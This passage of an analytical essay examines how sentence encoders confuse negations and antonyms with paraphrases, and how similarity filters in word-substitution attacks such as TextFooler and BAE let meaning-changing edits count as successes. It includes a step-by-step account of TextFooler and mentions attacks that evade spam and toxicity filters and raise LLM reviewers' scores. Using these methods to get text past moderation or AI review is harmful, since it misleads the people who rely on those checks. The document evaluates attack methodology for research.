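In *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022) tested this systematically on 114 pretrained encoders with a benchmark called SemAntoNeg. Each of its 3,152 items has a sentence and three candidates, and the encoder passes if it places the true paraphrase closest to the sentence. For "I'm guilty", the candidates are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last has the same meaning, and it is the only one that differs from the original in two places. An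 encoder whose scores mainly reflect shared words will pick one of the wrong answers.

Random guessing would score 33.3%. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, at the time the most downloaded encoder in the Sentence-BERT library, scored 1.9%. A score that far below chance means the encoder reliably chose a sentence with the opposite meaning. Models in the same general-purpose family scored between 1.9% and 35.4%. One small paraphrase model scored 0.03%, which is one correct item.

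Encoders tuned on natural language inference did far better, with scores between 66.6% and 93.6%. Their training data include contradictions, and Vahtola and colleagues suggest that these encoders did better partly because the data contain more negation. But encoders tuned this way can do worse on other tasks. A large BERT model tuned on inference scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where the best specialised models exceed 90%.

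In SemAntoNeg, the right answer differs from the original in more words than the wrong answers do, whereas the HEROS dataset keeps the size of the edit roughly constant. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, took 1,000 Reddit comments and altered each in six ways, including replacing a word with a synonym, an antonym, a random word or a typo, and negating the main verb. In a comment about something that had "boosted" the writer's self-esteem, the synonym was "increased" and the antonym was "lowered". They tested 60 encoders and adjusted each one's cosine similarities for its average on 250,000 random pairs, because some encoders give high scores to everything.

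MiniLM L6, a small transformer, appears in their results with two kinds of training:

| Training data | Synonym | Antonym | Main verb negated | Random word | Typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.871 | 0.858 |
| Paraphrases, including inference data | 0.913 | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.829 |

With question-and-answer training, the negated sentence scored higher than the synonym. Chiang and colleagues explain that an answer and its negation can both be valid answers to the same question, so this training does not push them apart. Paraphrase training lowered the negated sentence's score by 0.16, which they attribute to contradictions from the inference data serving as hard negatives. But the sentence with a harmless typo then scored only 0.017 higher than the negated one. Encoders retrained to distinguish negation, such as the one in *Learning Robust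 Negation Text Representations* (2025), also use negated sentences as hard negatives.

More training data alone didn't help. Encoders trained on all 32 available sets of sentence pairs were again insensitive to negation, perhaps because training on most of these pairs rewards matching topics. The usual benchmarks would not have revealed this. Pairs in HEROS share 93% of their words by one common measure, compared with 56% in the standard similarity benchmark. Encoders whose benchmark scores differed by less than 0.2 points behaved very differently on HEROS.

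Chiang and colleagues deliberately did not assign correct similarity scores to their pairs. They argue that a paraphrase detector should treat a sentence and its negation as different, while a search engine might reasonably treat them as similar. The sentences about England and Turkey posed the same difficulty.

The third of these tests, *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), checked 13 embedding models, including large language models and older encoders, against five expectations. One was that a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to a copy with one word replaced by its antonym. No model met all five. On pairs of questions from Quora, the five older encoders usually scored the antonym version as close to the original as the paraphrase, or closer by up to about 0.3. Only LLaMA-2 somewhat distinguished the two.

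Their figures also show that a raw cosine can't be interpreted without a baseline. They multiplied each average similarity by 1 minus the model's average cosine for random pairs. For the language model Bloom, sentences paired with a version that had a synonym swapped in scored 0.005 after this adjustment, which implies that random pairs had an average cosine above 0.99. A threshold of 0.98 on Bloom's embeddings would therefore count almost any two sentences as similar.

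### Is the blindness partly an artefact?

ALIGN-SIM compares a paraphrase, which may change most of the words, with an antonym edit, which changes one. The encoder's scores may therefore reflect how many words changed rather than a failure to register the opposite meaning. Newer work lets us judge how much this matters.

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, report that some embedding methods rated opposites as similar up to 99.9% of the time, and that switching from cosine to Euclidean distance improved results by 24–66%. Both figures are for source code, where the "opposites" were programs with, for example, a plus changed to a minus. On their natural-language data, short descriptions of programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow, the switch improved results by 3% at most. Switching could hardly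 help more when embeddings have length 1, because cosine and Euclidean distance then rank all pairs in the same order.

On the Stack Overflow texts, the widely used encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 gave sentences an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with their negated versions, 0.83 with versions containing synonyms and 0.77 with versions containing antonyms. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave 0.78, 0.79 and 0.72. These results resemble those on ordinary English, but they are limited evidence about film reviews or online comments because programming requests are a narrow kind of text and the automatic synonym tool changed more words than the negation tool did. BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, was 0.44 for the synonym pairs and 0.79 for the negated pairs.

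*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) notes that people usually express a denial by editing the affirmative sentence but restate a point by writing a new one, so opposites in naturally collected data tend to share more words than restatements do. When the study compared such pairs across nine encoder configurations and 20 base sentences, reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But when a factorial design varied meaning and wording separately, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons.

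Encoders do register a reversal, so the claim that embeddings cannot represent negation goes too far. But a filter that ranks real rewordings still confuses opposites with agreements. When the study paired closely worded opposites with distantly worded agreements, the AUROC was zero in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning that every opposite scored higher than every agreement.

Swapping one or two words at a time removes much of this confusion because all the candidates share most of their words with the original. HEROS is therefore the more relevant test for word-substitution attacks, and its results depend on the training data. An antonym usually scores somewhat lower than a synonym, but the size of the gap varies and negation can reverse it. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, also tested sentences with one altered word,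 generated for 1,200 chosen words. They expected a larger shift for antonyms and negations, but it did not clearly appear in any model, old or new, which they suggest was because of the high word overlap.

### Polarity is in the vector but barely moves the cosine

An encoder can register the difference between praise and complaint even when cosine similarity barely reflects it. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) measured sentiment polarity, meaning whether a sentence is positive or negative, in eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026, including Qwen3-Embedding. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings identified polarity with up to 91.3% accuracy, but sentence pairs with the same polarity had an average cosine only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than pairs with opposite polarities. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) similarly describes related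 texts of opposite sentiment falling within a range of cosines only 0.05 to 0.10 wide.

A simplified model shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and combines a part that encodes everything except polarity with a step of length a along a single polarity direction, forwards for positive sentences and backwards for negative ones. The step adds a² to the cosine of two sentences when their polarities match and subtracts a² when they are opposite, so the average gap is 2a². A gap of 0.003 means that a is about 0.039 and that polarity accounts for only 0.15% of the embedding's squared length.

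A classifier can still use such a small step. If the rest of a 1,024-dimensional embedding is spread evenly, it typically varies by about 1/√1,024, or 0.031, along any one direction. The step is 1.24 times that size, so a classifier that uses only the polarity direction can be right about 89% of the time. At the other end of the range, a gap of 0.064 gives a step of 0.18.

A sentiment classifier's weight vector points along the polarity direction, so reversing a sentence's sentiment can flip the output while barely changing the cosine similarity. *Semantically Rich* argues that training makes this worse by compressing the polarity direction. In its example, a search of customer reviews for what users dislike about a product returns reviews on the right subject but mixes positive and negative opinions.

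Encoders that match text with sound show a similar imbalance for negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured how far text embeddings moved when a description was edited. In CLAP, averaged over five versions, changing a negated description to an affirmative one moved the embedding 0.30 times as far as replacing one sound with another. In WAVE-7B, a newer model, the ratio was 0.12. In both models, the negated description was slightly closer to its affirmative opposite than to its own paraphrase. Shared wording may partly explain this last result, but it is a weaker explanation for the ratios, which compare two small edits.

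In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches text with images, to rank photographs for requests of the form "a X" and "no X". The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 11.2% of the time. Yet the difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" pointed in a fairly consistent direction across objects (an average cosine of 0.62), and scoring photographs along that direction put the right one first 70% of the time.

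To find out why the rankings didn't reflect this signal, the researchers split each request's embedding into a part that can be built from the embeddings of the objects it names and a remainder at right angles to it. A photograph's score is the sum of its scores on the two parts. The first part gives higher scores to photographs that contain the object, and its effect is large enough to outweigh that of the remainder, which encodes the "not". Multiplying the remainder by a large factor raised accuracy on "not X" from 12% to about 66%. This did not fix requests for neither of two objects, because the remainder itself then gave higher scores to photographs containing the objects.

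Matching sentences with photographs is a different task from comparing two sentences, so these percentages don't apply to similarity filters. The mechanism is the same, though, because the embedding contains the signal and a single score adds it to something much larger. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them to handle negation, still got "no X" right only 9% to 19% of the time. Alshehri and colleagues reached 88.7% accuracy by using the original CLIP to estimate the probability that the object was present and subtracting it from 1.

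## Why does searching for a flipped prediction find the pairs where similarity misleads?

A similarity score might seldom mislead for a single rewording picked at random. Searching for flipped predictions makes misleading scores much more common, because the search tries many rewordings of a text and keeps one that passes the similarity filter and changes the classifier's output. Some of these flips are model errors, but in others the rewording changed the text's correct label and still scored above the filter's threshold. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer errors to find, so real label changes make up more of the results.

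### Replacing one word at a time

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler. The program needs only the classifier's output probabilities and no access to its inner workings. Starting from a correctly classified text, it works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the probability of the correct label falls, then ranks the words by the size of the fall. It skips common function words such as "the" and "when".
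2. For the highest-ranked word, it collects the 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors. It drops any that fall below a word-similarity threshold or belong to a different part of speech.
3. It tries each remaining candidate in the text and compares the sentence embeddings before and after, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It drops candidates that fall below a sentence-similarity threshold.
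4. If any candidate flips the output, the program picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most and moves on to the next word.

In an invented example, a classifier rates the review "a lovely, gentle film" as positive with a probability of 0.97. Deleting "lovely" lowers the probability most, so the program starts there. None of the word's neighbours flips the prediction, but "cutesy" lowers the probability to 0.61, so the program keeps it. The program then replaces "gentle" with "tame", which lowers the probability to 0.44 and flips the prediction. Yet "a cutesy, tame film" is faint praise at best, and many readers would call it a complaint. Each new word was close to the one it replaced, but the program chose both because they lowered the probability of a positive rating.

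TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing an average of 16.7% of the words. The word ranking was essential, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random.

### Four attacks and their filters

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler and three similar attacks on the same two BERT classifiers. One was trained to sort AG News articles by topic and was 94.57% accurate before the attacks. The other was trained to sort Yelp customer reviews into positive and negative and was 97.31% accurate. The researchers drew 1,000 texts from each test set.

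| Attack | Source of new words | Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | 0.5 | 0.878 | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none | 64.95% | 92.23% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | none | 0.2 | 79.43% | 93.47% |
| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | none | 0.936 | 14.27% | 31.50% |

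BERT-Attack and BAE take their new words from a masked language model, which hides a word and predicts what could fill the gap. A word that fits the gap need not mean the same thing as the original. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) points out that a model filling in the missing verb between "I" and "you" may suggest either "love" or "hate". BERT-Attack's sentence-similarity threshold of 0.2 would exclude almost nothing, though it also limits the search to replacing 40% of the words. BAE uses a threshold of 0.936 and succeeds far less often, even though Hauser and colleagues describe it as otherwise similar. The classifiers were the same in every row, so an attack success rate such as 85% depends heavily on what the filter lets through, not only on BERT.

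The sentence threshold for TextFooler is sometimes given as 0.841 instead of 0.878. Both describe the same angle, θ = 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. The first is an angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, and the second is the cosine of θ. The odd value comes from a mistake in TextFooler's original program, which left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. The mistake is described in a code comment in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks. It made the filter stricter, because with the division, the same threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees, which is a cosine of zero. According to the same comments, the word threshold is 0.5 in the released program but 0.7 in the paper.

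The sentence filter is also weaker than its 0.878 threshold suggests. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so the changes can add up. The threshold allows each swap to turn the embedding by up to 28.6 degrees. Two such turns in the same direction would reduce the cosine to the original to 0.54, and three would reduce it to 0.07. In TextAttack's version, the comparison covers only 15 words and skips shorter texts. By the averaging formula for sentence embeddings, replacing one word in 15 with a completely unrelated one gives a cosine of 0.93, which is above the threshold.

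The finished texts drifted from the originals. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.57 between the AG News articles and the versions their program produced against BERT. When Hauser and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.878 but compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Without the sentence filter, the success rates were 88.79% and 91.40%, so the filter as Jin and colleagues had built it excluded very little.

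### Better classifiers, more false successes

Even a filter that works as intended lets some label changes through, and these can make up a much larger share of the flips than of the texts. Suppose that 1,000 altered texts pass the filter and that 50 of them, or 5%, have a different true label from the original. Suppose also that there are only two categories, that the classifier labeled every original correctly, and that it is right about 90% of the altered texts, whether or not their label changed. It then flips correctly on 45 of the 50 texts whose label changed and wrongly on 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 flips, 45, or 32%, are correct responses to a changed label.

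A better classifier that is right 98% of the time flips correctly on 49 texts and wrongly on 19. With the same filter and altered texts, 72% of the flips are now correct.

| Classifier's accuracy on altered texts | Correct flips | Wrong flips | All flips | Share of flips that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 68 | 72% |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

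If q is the share of altered texts whose label changed and a is the classifier's accuracy on them, the share of flips that are correct is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

This follows from Bayes' rule, as in screening for a rare disease, where a positive test can be more likely to be a false alarm than a real case. Half the flips are correct when the classifier's error rate equals the share of changed labels, which here means an accuracy of 95%.

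An evaluation that counts every flip as an error therefore understates progress. Going from 90% to 98% accuracy removes four fifths of the real errors but only about half of the flips. Even a perfect classifier would have 50 flips counted as errors. The evaluation also misses over-invariance, because it doesn't count the 5 texts on which the weaker classifier should have flipped but didn't.

This example assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on texts whose label changed and on texts whose label didn't. If the 98% classifier detected only 60% of the real changes, its prediction would flip correctly on 30 texts and wrongly on 19, and the share of flips that are correct would fall from 72% to 61%. The example also assumes that the altered texts are a random sample of those that pass the filter, but an attack doesn't choose them at random.

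### What changes when a search tries many candidates

Trying more candidates for each text raises the success rate. If the search tried candidates in random order and stopped at the first flip, the share of flips that are correct would stay the same, but nearly every text would eventually yield a flip. With 50 independent candidates per text, the search would find at least one flip for 92% of texts against a perfect classifier, 97% against the 98% classifier, and 99.9% against the 90% one. Every flip against the perfect classifier would be correct, but the success rate would be almost as high as against a classifier that gets a tenth of the altered texts wrong.

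Fifty is a realistic number. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for film reviews of about 20 words. Ranking the words takes about 20 of those queries, which leaves more than 140 for testing replacements. Candidates for the same word are not independent, so trying more of them has a smaller effect than this calculation suggests.

Real searches also rank the words and start with those that carry the sentiment, where more of the replacements change the correct label. If 200 of the 1,000 altered texts had a new label instead of 50, the share of correct flips would be 69% for the 90% classifier and 92% for the 98% one. Keeping the candidate that most lowers the probability of the original label raises this share further, because an accurate classifier lowers its probability for "positive" when a review really becomes less positive. Choosing the most similar text among the flips reduces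 the share, but only to the extent that the encoder scores synonyms higher than opposites.

A search can also find more real errors than a random sample would, because a classifier's errors are not spread evenly. Hauser and colleagues found that in TextFooler's Yelp attacks, the typical removed word had appeared 4,240 times in the training data and the typical inserted word only 19 times. A classifier has had little chance to learn what such rare words mean, so many of those flips could be real errors.

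BERT-Attack's typical new word, by contrast, had appeared 3,398 times in the Yelp data, so unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the flipped predictions. But only 36% of its new words were relatively more common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 75% of the words they replaced. The attack mostly swapped words typical of one opinion for words typical of the opposite one. These swaps fit real changes of sentiment better than TextFooler's rare words do, although a word can be more common in negative reviews without being negative itself.

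The calculation therefore shows how false successes can dominate, but not what share of a given attack's successes are false. Finding that share requires people to read the altered texts, and Hauser and colleagues' raters generally disagreed that the replacements had kept the meaning.

### Similarity filters in 2025 and 2026

Using similarity to stand in for an unchanged label predates TextFooler. In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a network to rewrite spam emails to get them past a spam filter. The network's reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability that the email was legitimate and the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten emails. One email asked whether the reader wanted "to never deal with" something again, and the network's version left out "never". The rewrite raised the probability of "not spam" about ninefold, but only to 0.05%.

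Later attacks often keep the same design but have better components. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest group of words that keeps the classifier's prediction stable when other words change, then replaces those words. For the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the group is "great" and "character". The method takes replacements from the nearest counter-fitted vectors and keeps the version with the highest sentence cosine to limit the change in meaning. Liang and colleagues call the words in these groups semantic anchors. If that is right, replacing them is most likely to alter what a review means, and the method relies on word and sentence embeddings to prevent this.

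In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers that can give several labels or invent new ones, including language models such as GPT-4o. They train a stand-in classifier and replace words with synonyms until its output flips or the cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.94. In their example, "Mike hate this awful food", the program targets "hate" and "awful" first. They cite average similarities above 0.95 as evidence of "strong textual consistency" but do not report checking whether human readers would still give the altered texts the same labels.

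Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when they tried more candidates. On tweets labelled with emotions, one altered text per tweet succeeded against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about 46% of the time on average. When they tried five, at least one succeeded 69% of the time. The attack steers each text towards the group of labels furthest from it in the embedding space. Increasing the number of groups from two to four raised the success rate from 38.0% to 50.4% and lowered the average similarity from 0.976 to 0.947. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to texts that depart further from the original meaning, which could also explain some of the extra successes.

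Some defences also use such thresholds. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) models an adversary who may send only messages whose cosine similarity to the original is above a limit such as 0.9. The limit is meant to keep the adversary from sending nonsense, and it may do that well. But a short edit that reverses a message can score far above 0.9, as the tests of negated sentences showed, so the limit does little to exclude messages with a different label.

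Researchers now use attacks designed for BERT to test much larger models. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and three other attacks on scientific papers that language models were reviewing. They describe the changes as subtle edits that preserve meaning, and count an attack as successful if it raises the paper's total score by at least one point. TextFooler succeeded on 85% to 92% of the papers, depending on the model. But changing a word in a scientific paper can change a claim, which should sometimes change the score, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many edits preserved the meaning.

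Lin and colleagues use BERTScore to measure how close AI-written reviews are in meaning to human ones. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other, using embeddings that depend on context. Pairs of human reviews had an average BERTScore of 0.840 when they reviewed the same paper and 0.847 when they reviewed different papers. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, did separate the two groups, at 0.41 and 0.22. Lin and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may reflect the standard language of reviews. A BERTScore of 0.84 therefore can't show that two reviews discuss the same paper, let alone that they agree about it.

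*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write altered texts and concludes that neither BERTScore nor sentence cosine reflects their quality. One altered spam message had a BERTScore of 0.83 and a Universal Sentence Encoder cosine of 0.29, so a filter set at 0.8 would accept it using BERTScore and reject it using cosine. The paper's attack instead has a language model rate each pair's similarity and keeps the texts that score above a threshold.

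## How often do human readers say that the meaning or the sentiment survived?

Estimates of how many altered texts are valid range from about 1% to 93%, and estimates for TextFooler alone include both 4% and 93%. The attacks, classifiers and texts differ between studies, but much of the spread comes from what researchers asked their readers. Some asked whether two texts were similar, some whether a change had kept the meaning, and some only whether the altered text was positive or toxic.

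### Similar, or the same in meaning?

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had people check 100 one-sentence film reviews that the program had altered to fool a recurrent network. Two native English speakers with a university education did each task independently. In one task, the judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. In another, they labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences as positive or negative, and the labels of the two versions agreed 92% of the time. For 100 natural language inference items altered to fool BERT, the figures were 0.86 and 85%.

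Some of the altered reviews are convincing examples of model error. One original complains of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network changed its output although the complaint is the same.

Morris and colleagues set workers on Mechanical Turk a more demanding task, which was to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". The workers saw both passages side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. The study used 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and dataset, and collected ten ratings for each attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which produces successive generations of altered texts and keeps the most damaging ones, averaged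 2.70. A rating of 3 means "not sure", so readers were on average undecided about TextFooler and leaned towards "no" for GeneticAttack.

Both studies used one-sentence film reviews. Morris and colleagues' raters gave TextFooler 3.37 on these, which is 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in the first study.

The wording of the two questions probably explains much of this gap. TextFooler had replaced about 15% of the words in the first study's reviews, so a reader comparing whole sentences could fairly call most pairs similar. The second question is about the changes themselves, which were highlighted. Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" leaves most of the sentence the same but changes its claim.

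Other differences may have contributed. Jin and colleagues' reviews were altered to fool the recurrent network, and the second study's were altered to fool BERT, which took slightly more replacements. Jin and colleagues used two screened volunteers, while the second study used paid crowd workers, who often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had answered at random. Neither team asked the same readers both questions, so the effect of the question's wording alone is unknown.

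In a first test run of their survey, Hauser and colleagues asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Many agreed that it does for "good" and "bad". The researchers then added a note explaining that both words fit into "Today was a ... day" but that swapping them clearly changes the meaning. Some workers had apparently judged whether the words fit the same contexts, and word vectors are also trained on the contexts in which words appear.

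Clumsy language may lower ratings too. Morris and colleagues mixed TextFooler's film reviews with genuine ones and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. A reader who sees "A grates, lanky flick" in place of "A grating, emaciated flick" may hesitate to say that the meaning survived, even though the opinion of the film is still clear.

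### The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks preserve meaning throughout. For each of the four attacks they ran on BERT, they collected 100 replacements and showed each one inside a fragment of about eleven words. Five workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The researchers counted a replacement as acceptable if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

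| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Acceptable replacements | Estimated share of attacks that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

BAE received the lowest ratings even though it has the strictest sentence filter of the four. PWWS does well when workers see only the two words, with 21% of its pairs acceptable, but this drops to 13% when they see the words in context. Its WordNet synonyms often match a sense of the original word that doesn't fit the sentence.

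An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues called it valid only if every replacement was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace exactly i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

Σ p(i) · qⁱ.

For TextFooler, one replacement is acceptable 24% of the time (q = 0.24), two together 5.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), three 1.4% and five less than 0.1%. The overall figure therefore depends almost entirely on the attacks that change very few words. When the researchers ran TextFooler on the Yelp training reviews, 26% of the altered texts differed from the original by only one or two words. If half of those changed a single word, they would contribute 0.13 × 24%, or 3.1%, and the two-word attacks would add 0.13 × 5.8%, or 0.8%. These two groups alone give 3.9%, close to the published 4%. The estimates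 for the four attacks range from 1% to 4% valid, which gives the paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning.

The multiplication is correct only if the replacements in a text are independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. Acceptable replacements may cluster, because some texts contain many words with good synonyms and others few. In the extreme case, where every attack replaces the same number of words and each text's replacements are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, however many words each one changed.

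The researchers argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous, for two reasons. First, a reader who sees several changes is less likely to say that the meaning survived, even if each change is acceptable alone. This is plausible, since small shifts add up. Second, most attacks choose the final replacement for its high sentence similarity, which makes it milder than the rest. But this seems to make the estimate too low. An attack that changes one word makes only a final replacement, so its chance of being valid should be higher than the 24% average, and these attacks supply most of the valid ones.

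The cut-off also matters, because a replacement with an average rating of 4.8 fails just like one rated 1, and a single failure makes the whole text invalid. Morris and colleagues' raters, who judged complete passages, were more lenient. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave TextFooler's passages an average of 0.57, while Hauser and colleagues' raters gave its single replacements an average of 0.41. Hauser and colleagues suspected that this may be partly because readers of a long passage don't look closely at every changed word. In the sample of 100 replacements, 24 were acceptable, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%, and the figure for two replacements anywhere from 3% to 11%.

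The most important limit is that the raters judged meaning, not labels. In AG News, one of the two datasets, the label is only the article's topic, and a replacement can change the meaning of a match report without changing its topic. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that BERT was right to change its output in 96% to 99% of the attacks. Finding out how often it was right would require asking readers for the label.

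### Asking for the label

For *TCAB* (2022), Asthana, Xie and colleagues ran twelve attack methods against BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, and collected about 1.5 million altered texts that had flipped a model's output. Three of their datasets were for sentiment (film reviews from IMDB, shorter ones from SST-2, and tweets about climate change), and three were for abuse (comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, tweets, and Civil Comments).

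Attacks on one film review in the collection produced one wrong flip and at least one that was probably right. The review ends by saying that the viewer is "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and another attack, PSO, changed it to "dazzling". XLNet's output went from negative to positive both times, and readers would probably agree, at least for BAE's version. TextFooler changed the same word to "incensed" (and "winds" to "gusty"), and XLNet's output was again positive, this time wrongly. An attack success rate counts all three flips equally.

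For the human check, the researchers drew about 30 altered texts for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each of the 5,581 texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was, without seeing the original. The researchers counted a label as preserved if the median rating was on the same side of 3 as the stored label, or exactly 3 for a tweet labelled neutral.

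The labels survived in 48.3% of the climate tweets, 50.7% of the SST-2 reviews and 52.4% of the IMDB reviews. In the three abuse datasets, they survived in 80.7% to 81.3%. If the figures for sentiment are right, about half of the "successful" attacks on sentiment classifiers altered the correct answer or at least made it unclear. The breakdown by attack gives reasons to doubt them, however:

| Attack | What it changes | SST-2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
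|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | whole words | 31% | 45% | 79% |
| TextFooler | whole words | 43% | 41% | 74% |
| Pruthi | spelling | 61% | 50% | 78% |
| DeepWordBug | spelling | 58% | 80% | 84% |

BAE's low figure on SST-2 is consistent with its method, which fills a gap with any word that suits the context. Besides inserting "satisfied", it changed "never manages" to "still manages" and "rotten pulp" to "fresh pulp". The figures for misspellings are harder to accept. The Pruthi attack limits how many words it changes, and in the published examples it misspells one word, as in "amateirish". IMDB reviews average 231 words, so a few typos can hardly reverse the opinion in one, yet by this count only half of the reviews kept their label.

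The scoring rule probably explains some of these losses. In a dataset with only positive and negative texts, a median of exactly 3 counts as a lost label, so a review that readers find mixed is treated like one whose sentiment has reversed. Asthana and colleagues also report no ratings of unaltered texts, so we can't tell how many labels the attacks destroyed and how many the workers would have disputed anyway. The 2023 study *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* avoids this problem by comparing people's accuracy on altered and unaltered texts. The IMDB percentages for individual attacks are also based on only about 45 texts each, so they could easily be off by 15 points.

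The abuse figures are more favourable partly because toxic comments often contain several insults, whereas the sentiment of a short film review may depend on a single adjective. One Wikipedia comment begins by calling someone a "moron" and also mentions "fools" and people "with small or with no brains". When the attack TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", XLNet labelled the comment "non-toxic", but it is still plainly abusive.

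The design of the abuse test could also raise its figures. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had recognised as toxic, because evading a filter is the more realistic aim. A preserved label therefore always means that the workers still found the comment toxic. If they were quick to call comments toxic, the share of preserved labels would rise whatever the attack had done. The test also can't show how often an edit makes a harmless comment look abusive to a classifier. Even so, roughly a fifth of the altered comments no longer struck the median reader as toxic, and for those the classifier's change of output was defensible.

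Human checks are expensive, and few datasets consist entirely of examples that people have confirmed. Asthana and colleagues paid about $3,200 to have well under 1% of their texts rated. Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark made with 14 attack methods, contains only human-verified attacks, but there are only about 5,000 of them.

### What happens when people choose the words

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether valid attacks are feasible at all by having people carry them out. They recruited 43 Mechanical Turk workers and trained them on three warm-up tasks. The workers then tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB reviews. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt, the interface showed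 how the model's confidence had changed.

The workers flipped the prediction on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a warm-up task where they didn't have to keep the meaning, they had flipped 86%. The researchers then ran four programs on the same reviews. A separate group of readers, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, rated the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 readers per text. A mean rating above 3 counted as positive and below 3 as negative.

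| Who chose the words | Predictions flipped | Sentiment kept, among flips | Sentiment kept, among texts that didn't flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | – |

(TextFooler failed on only one review, so its 100% in the last column means little. SememePSO, the program called PSO above, failed on none.)

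People preserved the sentiment less often than any of the programs, despite instructions to keep the meaning. Their successful edits moved the average rating by 1.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler's. One likely reason is that they looked for words that would change the model's confidence, and in a review those words often express the opinion.

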